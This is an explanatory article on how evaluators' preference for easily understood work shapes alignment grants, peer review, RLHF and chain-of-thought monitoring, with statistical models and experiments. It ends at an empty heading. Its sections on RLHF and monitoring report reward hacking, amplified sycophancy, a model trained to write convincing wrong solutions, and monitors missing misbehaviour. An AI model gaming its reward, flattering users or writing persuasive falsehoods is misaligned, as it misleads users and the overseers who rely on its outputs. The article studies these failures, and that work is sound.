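# How evaluators' preference for what they can easily understand shapes alignment research and AI outputs

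## What legibility means and who does the selecting

Legibility is how easily a given evaluator can follow a piece of work in the time available. It matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because people and models with little time judge both the research and the systems' outputs. Suppose a grantmaker has half an hour to choose between two research proposals that would teach the field equally much. One describes a familiar kind of experiment, which she understands in five minutes. The other builds on mathematics she has never used, and when her time is up she still couldn't tell a colleague what the team would do in its first month, so she funds the experiment.

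The funder's choice is reasonable, since she can hardly vouch for a plan she does not understand. But if she and her colleagues choose this way in every round, researchers who want grants will learn to propose what a stranger can understand in five minutes, and some of those who can't will find other work. This is selection pressure, the tendency of an evaluator's repeated choices to make the favoured features more common. The evaluator may be a grantmaker, a reviewer, a paid rater or another AI model, and need not intend the result.

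### Legibility and its neighbours

Legibility depends on the reader as well as the text. A specialist in that unfamiliar mathematics might have finished the second proposal first.

Legibility is easy to confuse with checkability, which is how readily an evaluator can find out whether the work is right. An applicant's claim that a pilot study halved a model's rate of deceptive answers is easy to understand, but a reviewer can't check it without the data. Work can also be easy to check but hard to understand. If someone offers two large numbers as the factors of a still larger one, a reader can check the answer by multiplying them, even with no idea how anyone found them.

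Quality is whatever the evaluator is meant to select for, such as correctness in a mathematical solution, soundness in a paper, or later usefulness in a grant. An output can have either quality or legibility without the other. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score the chain of thought, the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Under their rubric, a chain of thought can be fully legible even if its reasoning is confused or follows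 wrong paths.

Persuasiveness is how much a text raises an evaluator's approval, whether or not the text is correct. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to write wrong solutions that a checker would accept, and its mistakes became subtler as training went on. In one example, the model translated the problem's words into the wrong equation. A reader can easily follow such a solution and be convinced of something false. A text can also persuade without being legible, as when a page of dense notation impresses a reviewer who cannot explain it.

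There are still good reasons to prefer clear work. People who understand their problem often explain it well, and a reader who can follow an argument has at least a chance of finding its flaws. How much merit the grantmaker gives up by favoring clarity depends on how strongly clarity and merit are correlated in the proposals she reviews. A simple statistical model can make this relation exact.

### One word, several definitions

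The political scientist James C. Scott brought the word "legibility" into wide use with his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), about governments that simplify what they govern. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), his own summary in Cato Unbound, describes a road between two towns in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work well for the people who use them, but an ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77" because there are several Durham Roads.

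Officials could also change the thing they were trying to read. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony learned to measure a forest by its timber, then planted forests that were easy to count, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. Yields were good for nearly a century, then fell steeply as the soil became depleted. France taxed houses by their doors and windows, a quick and fairly accurate guide to size, and peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. The window tax is close to selection pressure in the sense used for grants and AI models, because the assessor only wanted a convenient measure, but people changed how they built houses in response to it.

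Scott chose his cases to illustrate a danger, so they are poor evidence of how often simplification fails. Venkatesh Rao applied the idea to companies and private life in Ribbonfarm's *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* (2010). He grants that standard time zones and the metric system brought large benefits as well as local drawbacks. In his account, the mistake is made by an observer who fails to understand something complicated and concludes that it is irrational. A reviewer makes the same mistake when she assumes a proposal is flawed because it confuses her, though some proposals really are confused.

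AI researchers have since given the word several technical meanings. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) complain in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that earlier work defines it inconsistently. For Emmons and colleagues, reasoning is legible if the person who asked the question could follow it without outside help. They score it from 0 to 4, giving 0 to gibberish and to reasoning in a different language from the prompt. A language model applies the rubric in place of a human reader.

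Roytburg and colleagues ask instead whether a weaker model can use the text. They cut a strong model's reasoning off at many points, give each fragment to a small model, and record whether the small model reaches the right answer. Their main score, first-order transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy over all the cuts. Reasoning that stated the answer in its first line would do very well on that score, so they add another for how evenly the gains are spread.

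The definition of Kirchner and colleagues is the most demanding. A text is legible to a reader who understands it well enough to spot any error. Their formal version involves a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which accepts or rejects them, and it has two conditions:

- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: no prover from the same family of models, even one built to deceive, can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution.

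No person or model meets these conditions perfectly. In practice the researchers look for checkability, in the sense used above: the verifier should accept most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and have a low false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right) under a limited set of attacks.

The same text can pass one of these tests and fail another. A solution in plain English with one bad line that most readers miss would earn full marks for legibility on the Emmons rubric because it reads smoothly, although Emmons and colleagues apply the rubric only where the model's final answer was correct. It would fail by the standard of Kirchner and colleagues, because readers accept something false. If the line were fixed and the whole solution translated into Finnish for an English-speaking user, the Emmons score would drop to zero, but a small model that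 reads Finnish could use the text as well as before. A finding about "legibility" under one definition may therefore not hold under another. Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) extends the word to problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand.

### Four processes of selection

**Grant rounds.** The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a recent round in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute assessed more than 800 applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. It shortlisted 101, so roughly seven in eight were rejected before the in-depth expert review. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants make their case, working with them on their budgets, their plans and their "theory of change", the account of how the work would lead to the hoped-for result.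 Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals in depth, and 60 won funding.

Funders can make their first selection from very little text. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large private funder, opened a call worth about $40 million for technical AI safety research. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which takes a minute or two to read. The funder's *Request for proposals technical AI safety research* set a two-week target for inviting strong applicants to write a full proposal.

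Full proposals get more time. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), reviewers for two UK research councils reported a median of five hours per application, though only 11% of the people surveyed replied. Panel meetings are faster. US National Institutes of Health panels usually discuss an application for 10 to 15 minutes, according to *Questions and Answers Table of Contents*, a guide for applicants archived in 2009. They generally don't discuss about the bottom half of applications, according to NIAID's *First-Level Peer Review*, archived in 2019. Practice may have changed since then.

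A funder eventually sees the results of the projects it paid for, but it rarely learns what the rejected ones would have found. Pollitt and colleagues know of no systematic study of whether review picks the best research, apart from work that counts publications and similar immediate outputs. They also estimate that applicants bear 89% of the cost of the application process, which gives them a strong reason to learn what reviewers like.

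**Conference peer review.** Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Several volunteers score and comment on each submitted paper, then a more senior volunteer, called an area chair, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. ICLR (2026), one of the main conferences, received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. It accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of all submissions but 39% of the 13,763 that reached a decision, since authors withdrew many papers and the organisers rejected others on procedural grounds. Submissions to NeurIPS, another main conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) lists finding enough reviewers and area chairs among the difficulties.

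The surveys collected in *A billion-dollar donation* (2021) report typical review times of 5 to 8.5 hours per journal manuscript, all based on reviewers' own recollection. A conference reviewer with four papers and one deadline may well spend less on each. Whether a result is correct sometimes becomes clear later, when other teams build on it or fail to reproduce it. Rejected papers often appear elsewhere, so researchers can eventually compare how they and the accepted papers fared, which is much harder to do with unfunded grant proposals.

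Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. To collect preference data, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

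The raters therefore judge only a sample of answers, and the reward model applies their preferences to all later ones. If they slightly prefer answers that are easy to read, that preference becomes part of the training target. Rating time varies by task. Kirchner and colleagues gave their human checkers 45 seconds per solution, but they chose that limit for an experiment on checking, so it isn't evidence of how long ordinary rating takes. They also trained their verifier with the same kind of comparison formula, using labels for which solution was correct instead of which one a person liked. Such labels are possible in arithmetic, but nobody has an answer key for career advice or a research plan, so approval may be the only signal.

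**Chain-of-thought monitoring.** A model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. A monitor, either a person or another model, reads the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a stated plan to trick the user into granting access to a computer. The developer can then block the action or investigate. A monitor model can read long reasoning in seconds, while people can read only a small share of what a widely used system writes.

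The monitor's verdict determines which actions go through. Readability can also influence which models developers build. Emmons and colleagues offer their scores for tracking how design decisions affect monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing and why.

A readable trace can still leave it unclear which steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps from one solution to a geometry problem. In both, the model remarks that it may have made an error, and the two remarks look equally important in the text. The researchers restarted the model many times from different points in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. One remark made no difference, while the other, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, raised the chance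 of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%. A monitor in everyday use has only the text. Testers who plant misbehaviour know whether the monitor caught it, but a developer may never hear of a real case that the monitor missed.

| Setting | Who evaluates | Time available | What the choices select | Does anyone learn the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant round | Funder's staff, outside experts, a panel | Minutes for a short first-stage text; about five hours for a full application | Projects, and ways of writing proposals | In part, and late, for funded projects |
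| Conference peer review | Volunteer reviewers and area chairs | Probably a few hours per paper | Papers, topics and styles | Sometimes, through later use or failed replication |
| RLHF | Human raters, then a reward model | Varies for raters; a moment for the reward model | Habits of the trained model | Where an answer key exists |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | A person or a monitor model | Seconds for a model, longer for a person | Actions that go ahead; model designs | In planted tests, seldom in everyday use |

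### What different kinds of evidence can settle

One way to test whether clear writing persuaded the grantmaker is to give some readers the mathematical proposal as it stands and others a plainer version with the same content. If the scores differ, the wording caused the difference, unless the editor also changed what the proposal claims while making it plainer. Unlike the grantmaker, though, these readers have no money to hand out and no colleagues to answer to.

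Records of past funding rounds show how panels decided when real money was at stake. But applicants who write clearly may also be better scientists, so a link between readable proposals and funding could come from either a biased panel or a discerning one. Telling the two apart requires a measure of merit that does not come from the panel. Researchers can get one by having teams carry out the proposed work and comparing the results with the experts' earlier scores. This is expensive, and it favours projects whose value becomes clear before the study ends.

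RLHF leaves far better records than grant review does. Preference data sets contain many comparisons, some of them on questions with known answers, so researchers can check whether raters and reward models pick the readable answer even when it is wrong. To learn how a model will behave after training on those preferences, they have to train one. While a grant panel chooses among the proposals it receives, a training run repeatedly generates new outputs and adjusts the model toward higher scores, so a bias too small to notice in the data could grow large by the end.

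Where nobody has run an experiment, people who have made grants or applied for them can still describe pressures that don't appear in any data set. For example, a researcher may never propose a project because no funder would have understood it. But these people also have a grievance or a policy to defend, and nobody counts the grant rounds in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

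## When choosing what is easy to follow also chooses what is good

Plant and animal breeders face much the same problem as a grantmaker who judges merit partly by clarity. They want to breed from the individuals with the best genes but must choose by traits they can measure. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) reviews the mathematics breeders use, which works just as well for proposals, papers and model outputs.

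### A worked model of one round

Suppose an evaluator gives each proposal the score

S = q + b·l + e

where q is the proposal's quality, l is its legibility to her, and e is random error in her judgment. The weight b measures how much she favours legibility. At b = 0 she ignores it, and at b = 1 an extra unit of clarity raises the score as much as an extra unit of quality. All three quantities follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a unit is one standard deviation and about one proposal in six lies more than a unit above average. The error is independent of the other two. The correlation between quality and legibility is r, which is positive if clear proposals tend to be better and negative if they tend to be worse.

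She funds the top tenth. On a bell curve the top tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, which is the height of the curve at the cut-off (0.1755) divided by the share selected. But some of those high scores come from clarity or luck, so average quality rises by less:

gain in quality = 1.755 · cov(q,S) / sd(S)

The covariance of quality with the score, cov(q,S), is 1 + b·r, and the standard deviation of the score, sd(S), is √(2 + b² + 2b·r). If the evaluator ignored clarity, she would gain the full 1.755 without errors in judging quality and 1.24 with them.

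| Correlation r | Gain if she ignores legibility (b = 0) | Gain if she weights it equally (b = 1) | Best possible b | Gain at the best b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.37 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.42 | 1.28 |
| 0 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.24 |
| −0.5 | 1.24 | 0.62 | −0.67 | 1.33 |

So a strong preference for clarity helps slightly when clarity is a decent guide to merit, loses about a fifth of the gain when clarity is no guide at all, and loses half when clear proposals tend to be worse. The preference breaks even when the two gains are equal, which means (1 + r)/√(3 + 2r) = 1/√2. Squaring and rearranging gives 2r² + 2r − 1 = 0, whose root between −1 and 1 is (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37. A milder preference breaks even at a lower correlation, about 0.22 when b = 0.5, while an evaluator who judged only on legibility would need a correlation of about 0.71.

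The best weight comes from a regression, as in the breeders' theory. The evaluator predicts quality from her impression of the content (q + e) and the proposal's legibility. The regression weights on these are in the ratio 1 − r² to r, so the ideal b is r/(1 − r²). She should therefore give legibility some credit whenever r is positive and mark legible work down when r is negative, as a buyer might distrust a sales pitch for being too smooth.

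If her errors have variance v instead of 1, the ideal weight becomes v·r/(1 − r²). A generalist whose error variance is four times a specialist's should give clarity four times as much weight. This is a good reason for a hurried grantmaker to rely on clarity, but it assumes that she knows r, which few funders have measured.

Clear proposals can also get funded more often without any bonus for clarity. Suppose r is 0, but the evaluator's error variance is 0.5 for clear proposals and 2 for obscure ones. A sensible evaluator trusts her impression of an obscure proposal less, so she pulls her estimate of it further towards the average. If she funds everything she estimates to be at least one standard deviation above average, she will fund 11% of the clear proposals and only 4% of the obscure ones, even though the two groups are equally good. Telling her to ignore clarity would not help, because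 she needs more time or a colleague who knows the field to judge the obscure proposals more accurately.

The funded proposals give a poor estimate of r. The textbook *Statistical Rethinking* explains why in its chapter *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*. If reviewers care about both newsworthiness and trustworthiness, selection alone can make the two negatively related among accepted studies, because a study that is weak on one gets in only by being strong on the other. In the worked model with b = 1, a correlation of 0.5 among all proposals shrinks to about 0.06 among the funded tenth, and a correlation of 0 becomes about −0.38. Someone who studied only the funded proposals could conclude that clarity is a worthless guide to quality even when it is a good one among all proposals.

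### When clear writing becomes cheap

The model treats r as fixed, but it can change as writers respond to the evaluator. Clear writing is a sign of a capable researcher only if capable researchers find it easier to produce than others do. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out this logic for education. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and an employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Education adds nothing to output, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Getting y* units leaves a less productive worker with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1, and a more productive worker with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So when y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, and the employer's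 belief that educated workers are more productive turns out to be correct.

If clear writing replaces education as the signal, and software cuts its cost to a twentieth for everyone, a weak applicant at y* = 1.5 pays less than 0.08 to gain 1, so everybody writes clearly. The employer could in principle restore the separation by demanding between 20 and 40 units, but there is a limit to how clear prose can be. Applicants then hardly differ in legibility, and the remaining differences are a poor guide to ability.

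In Spence's model, an employer watches how each hire performs and revises its beliefs. A funder gets so little such feedback that it could keep rewarding clarity long after r has fallen.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before large language models came into wide use, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, and tailoring predicted who would finish the job. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. Using a model of the earlier market, they estimate that tailoring had a correlation of 0.55 with ability. When they simulated that market without this signal, employers hired workers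 in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

These employers, on a large online labour platform, adjusted after an AI writing tool arrived. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Employers gave more weight to work histories instead. Other readers may be slower to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI writing is now common. Tailoring also reflects relevance more than legibility, so the 0.55 is at best a rough hint of what r might once have been for proposals.

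However, selection need not get worse when clear writing becomes easier to produce. In a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* tested an older kind of software that did not generate text. Employers hired the jobseekers who received help 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and there was no evidence that employers were less satisfied afterwards. An earlier version (2023) estimates that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.2 standard deviations in the quality of the extra hires. Its "clarity view" is that better writing helps employers see ability.

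In the worked model, this means a smaller error variance. Halving that variance raises the gain at b = 0 from 1.24 to 1.43, so writing help can make legibility useless as a signal and still improve the choice. The two kinds of software probably differ in how much of the content they supply. A tool that corrects a jobseeker's errors makes her own record easier to read, while a language model can also supply the evidence that she has read the job posting and thought about it.

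### When effort follows the reward

Authors can also change the work itself. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their effort among tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. One example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would drill the tested basics and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

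Their starkest result is about a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without any. For a fixed wage, the builder will happily put in a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it. Any bonus for timeliness, however small, would lead him to put all of that effort into finishing on time, so the best contract has no bonus.

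In research, explaining a project is closer to what evaluators measure, and they don't see much of the checking. A month of polishing a proposal takes time away from looking for the flaw in its main experiment. The researchers who shift the most effort make their proposals more legible but lower in quality, which lowers r. The average quality of all the proposals also falls, but the selection formula doesn't capture this loss because it measures gains relative to the pool the evaluator receives.

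The argument reverses when one task helps the other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of extra effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder for the worker as effort on it increases. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one task makes the other harder, and negative if it makes the other easier. Many researchers find the flaws in their own plan only when they try to explain it. For them, explaining the plan makes it easier to improve, so C₁₂ is negative and a funder should reward clear explanation more strongly than its direct value justifies.

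Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask argument to AI training. In their model, an AI system divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. They compute a distortion index for each dimension by dividing the weight that drives the system's behaviour by the weight its designers intended. If the evaluation and the designers' real aims count equally in the first weight, and the evaluation values readability at twice its true worth, the index is 1.5 for readability and 0.5 for anything the evaluation misses, such as an error deep in a proof.

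Wang and Huang conclude that any training method will lead to some neglect of qualities that aren't evaluated. But their basic model assumes that effort on one dimension of quality never improves another, which excludes cases where explaining an argument helps to correct it. Their theorem therefore supports pessimism about legibility less strongly than it first appears to.

### Goodhart's law

These are all cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975.

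*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy's variance is ε² times the goal's variance, the correlation between measure and goal is 1/√(1 + ε²). For the evaluator who ignores legibility, ε² is 1 and the correlation is 0.71, so she gains 1.24 instead of 1.755.

A good correlation over ordinary cases guarantees little at the extremes. In the worked model, stricter selection keeps helping as long as cov(q,S) is positive. With b = 1 and r = 0, funding the top hundredth instead of the top tenth raises the gain from 1.01 to 1.54. This result depends on the model's use of bell curves. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which summarises results for several kinds of distribution, stricter selection remains useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy. As extreme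 discrepancies become relatively more common, stricter selection first becomes useless and then harmful, so that the highest-scoring items are worse than those a little below them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the goal and the discrepancy are dependent, as they would be if clear work also tends to be better.

The danger in selecting for legibility therefore comes from the few texts that readers find extremely convincing for reasons unrelated to merit. A hundred proposals may include no such text, but a language model can write millions of answers, and training pushes it towards whichever score highest.

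### The same pressure in RLHF

Developers usually limit that push with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing answer y, and let u(y) be the score the reward model gives that answer. Training adjusts the model's probabilities p(y) to maximize the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from p₀. A large β keeps p close to p₀.

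At the optimum, no shift of a little probability from one answer to another can improve the total. This requires u(y) − β·log(p(y)/p₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, and solving for p(y) gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(u(y)/β)

*EXACT* (2026) has the full derivation. The formula is the exact solution of the idealised problem, and practical training algorithms only approximate it.

Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the starting model, but one is a unit more legible, and the reward model gives legibility a weight of 0.2. Under the formula that links scores to raters' choices, that weight corresponds to raters picking the clearer answer 55% of the time, a preference few people would notice. At β = 1, the trained model also chooses the clearer of the two 55% of the time, but this rises to 88% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05.

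Repeated training compounds the effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training, each starting from the result of the last, have the same theoretical optimum as one round at β/k. In its experiments, both approaches reached similar reward-model scores, but the repeated rounds did better on the true objective, so the training path also matters.

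The formula amplifies any reward for quality just as strongly. If the reward is the score S from the worked model, and the starting model's answers follow the same bell curves, training raises average quality by cov(q,S)/β. With b = 1 and r = 0, the gain is 1 at β = 1, which is about the same as the gain from funding the top tenth, and 2 at β = 0.5. Training makes the average answer worse only if b·r is below −1. So a mild preference for readable answers is not disastrous if the answers follow those bell curves, but whether they do is the main uncertainty.

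The evidence suggests that a correlation between what is easy to follow and what is good may not hold for long once a model is optimised for the former. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a reward that correlates with the true goal over the starting model's behaviour, but ending up with worse performance on that goal than the starting model. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a fair guide to short journeys until self-driving cars were trained to maximise it. The cars then blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but stranded everyone trying to join it. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran RLHF on a language model, using a larger reward model's score as the true score. That score started at 16.37, fell to 9.16 after training with no penalty for departing from the starting model, and reached 16.81 with the best setting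 of the usual penalty. Their theory also implies that the penalty should be stronger when the initial correlation is weaker.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for when training amplifies a particular habit, such as writing smoothly while being wrong. At the training optimum, the habit becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(u/β) among the starting model's answers, where u is the reward and a smaller β means heavier optimization pressure. Under light pressure, the habit becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. Under heavy pressure, a few answers with extreme rewards can determine the result. If the starting model almost never shows the habit, training has little to amplify.

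They tested the idea on sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This can happen without anyone wanting flattery, and the same calculation would apply to a slight preference for wrong answers that are easy to read.

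### Predictions

If evaluators reward legibility itself, making a text clearer without changing its content should raise its score, whether the content is good or bad. If clear wording only helps evaluators make fewer errors, it should raise the scores of good work and lower those of bad work. An experiment to distinguish these explanations needs to include texts known to be bad, because clearer wording should raise the scores of good texts in either case.

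In records of real decisions, even an unbiased evaluator can seem to favour clarity. In the worked model, if evaluators give no bonus for clarity (b = 0) and clarity has a correlation of 0.5 with merit (r = 0.5), the funded tenth is still 0.62 standard deviations clearer than average. A better test of bias compares proposals that received the same score. In the model, the clearer ones turn out worse on average if evaluators give clarity more than its ideal weight, and better if they give it less. If complex writing is correlated with merit, as it might be in a highly technical field, any bonus for clarity is too much.

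If b is positive, raters and reward models should choose some legible wrong answers over less legible correct ones in preference data with known answers. RLHF should then make outputs more legible as β falls. If legibility and correctness become less correlated during training, human checkers should also accept a larger share of the trained model's wrong answers than of the starting model's.

As AI writing spreads, evaluators who soon see how their choices turn out will probably give less weight to polish, as employers on Freelancer.com did. Grantmakers will probably change more slowly because they wait longer for results.

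## Experiments that change the wording and keep the content

When readers are randomly assigned different wordings of the same content, the difference in their average scores measures b, the weight on legibility in the worked model. Most of the experiments on people are small, and their results seem to conflict. Some readers give a text lower scores when it is harder to read, while others are impressed.

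### Needlessly long words

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) reports that 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates polled admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, he took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective he could with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. A milder version changed every third such word. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence. On a combined scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the original excerpts averaged 0.67, the milder rewrites −0.17 and the full rewrites −2.1. He found no sign that the effect depended on how good the essay was, but with 71 readers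 spread over 18 versions, the study was unlikely to detect such a difference.

Replacing words from a thesaurus can also make a sentence read badly, so Oppenheimer tried the reverse. From 25 sociology dissertation abstracts, he chose the one with the highest proportion of long words and replaced those words with short ones by a similar mechanical rule. Students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified text and 4.26 for the original, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations among 85 readers. Another 39 students read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the simpler translation rated the author as more intelligent, whether or not they knew who he was.

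Oppenheimer's explanation is processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to read. An author's intelligence is hard to judge, so readers partly go by how hard the text was to read. Two further experiments kept the words the same and changed only the printing. In the first, 51 students read the same essay in a normal or a hard-to-read font, and rated the author's intelligence at 4.50 with the normal font and 4.04 with the other. In the second, 27 students read either clean copies or faded, streaky ones from a printer low on toner. The effect reversed, with ratings of 4.0 for clean copies and 5.0 for faded ones. Students with faded copies could see why the page was hard to read, and Oppenheimer thinks they overcorrected for the bad printing.

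The statistics are weaker than Oppenheimer presents them. He reports the overall result of the thesaurus experiment as significant at the 5% level, but the test value he prints corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. A simpler test for a steady decline from the original to the full rewrite is significant. The font result is significant only on a one-sided test. Results this close to the threshold usually overstate the true effect, although all five experiments came out in the direction he predicted.

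### Impressive additions

Other experimenters added something useless to a text, and its ratings rose. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers. He added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects", a topic neither abstract dealt with, and included an equation adapted from a paper on reaction times.

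On a scale from 0 to 100, readers rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average. Readers with degrees in the humanities or social sciences gave it 6.6 extra points, and those in other fields such as education gave it 13.9. The 69 readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not rate it higher, with an average change of −1.3. Eriksson counts readers with medical degrees as unaffected too, but he had only 16 of them, and their average gain of 3.0 is compatible with anything from a small loss to a large gain. Experience with research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

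Weisberg and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe its design in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. In the experiment, 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts rated explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a cause, while bad ones only restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned irrelevant brain scans. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Mentioning brain scans raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts gave lower ratings to good explanations that mentioned brain scans. If the brain scans had helped the novices and students judge the explanations, these readers would have rated the bad ones lower.

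The effect has mostly held up. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own online study, 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors, rated up to four explanations each. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise grew. In their fitted model, it disappears somewhere between a natural science degree and a neuroscience doctorate. But experts were no better than other readers at telling good explanations from bad, and some gave high ratings to explanations that explained nothing.

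Väth and colleagues also tested a single example on 887 biology and biochemistry students over 15 years and found a different pattern. On a scale from −2 to 2, adding the neuroscience lowered the good explanation's rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's. Results varied widely between classes and stabilized only after about 400 students, which is a reason for caution about every experiment here with a few dozen readers.

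A related claim, that pictures of brains make a text more credible, has held up less well. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, which found little or no effect.

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) used readers who were much more like the people who select AI research. The researchers took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated the summary in other sections, pasted in the submission's abstract, and wrote out answers the reviewer had already given as multiple-choice ratings. Each of 458 people who had reviewed or overseen other papers at the conference then judged one review, in either its short or long form.

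The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73. A randomly chosen rating of a long version was higher than a rating of the short version of the same review 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The largest gain was for coverage, although the padding covered nothing new. Ratings of how well the reviewer understood the paper also rose slightly. The gain was 0.39 among the more senior evaluators, who oversee reviewers, and 0.58 among ordinary reviewers, but with 124 senior evaluators the difference could be due to chance.

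This bias favours AI-written reviews. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus et al., 2026) compared human reviews of 1,000 conference papers with 11,000 reviews by five AI models. Human reviews averaged 532 words and punctuation marks, and GPT-5's averaged 1,449. All five models wrote longer reviews than people did, and four wrote text that scored as much harder to read on a standard readability formula. The AI reviews still often missed weaknesses that human reviewers noticed.

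### When difficulty helps

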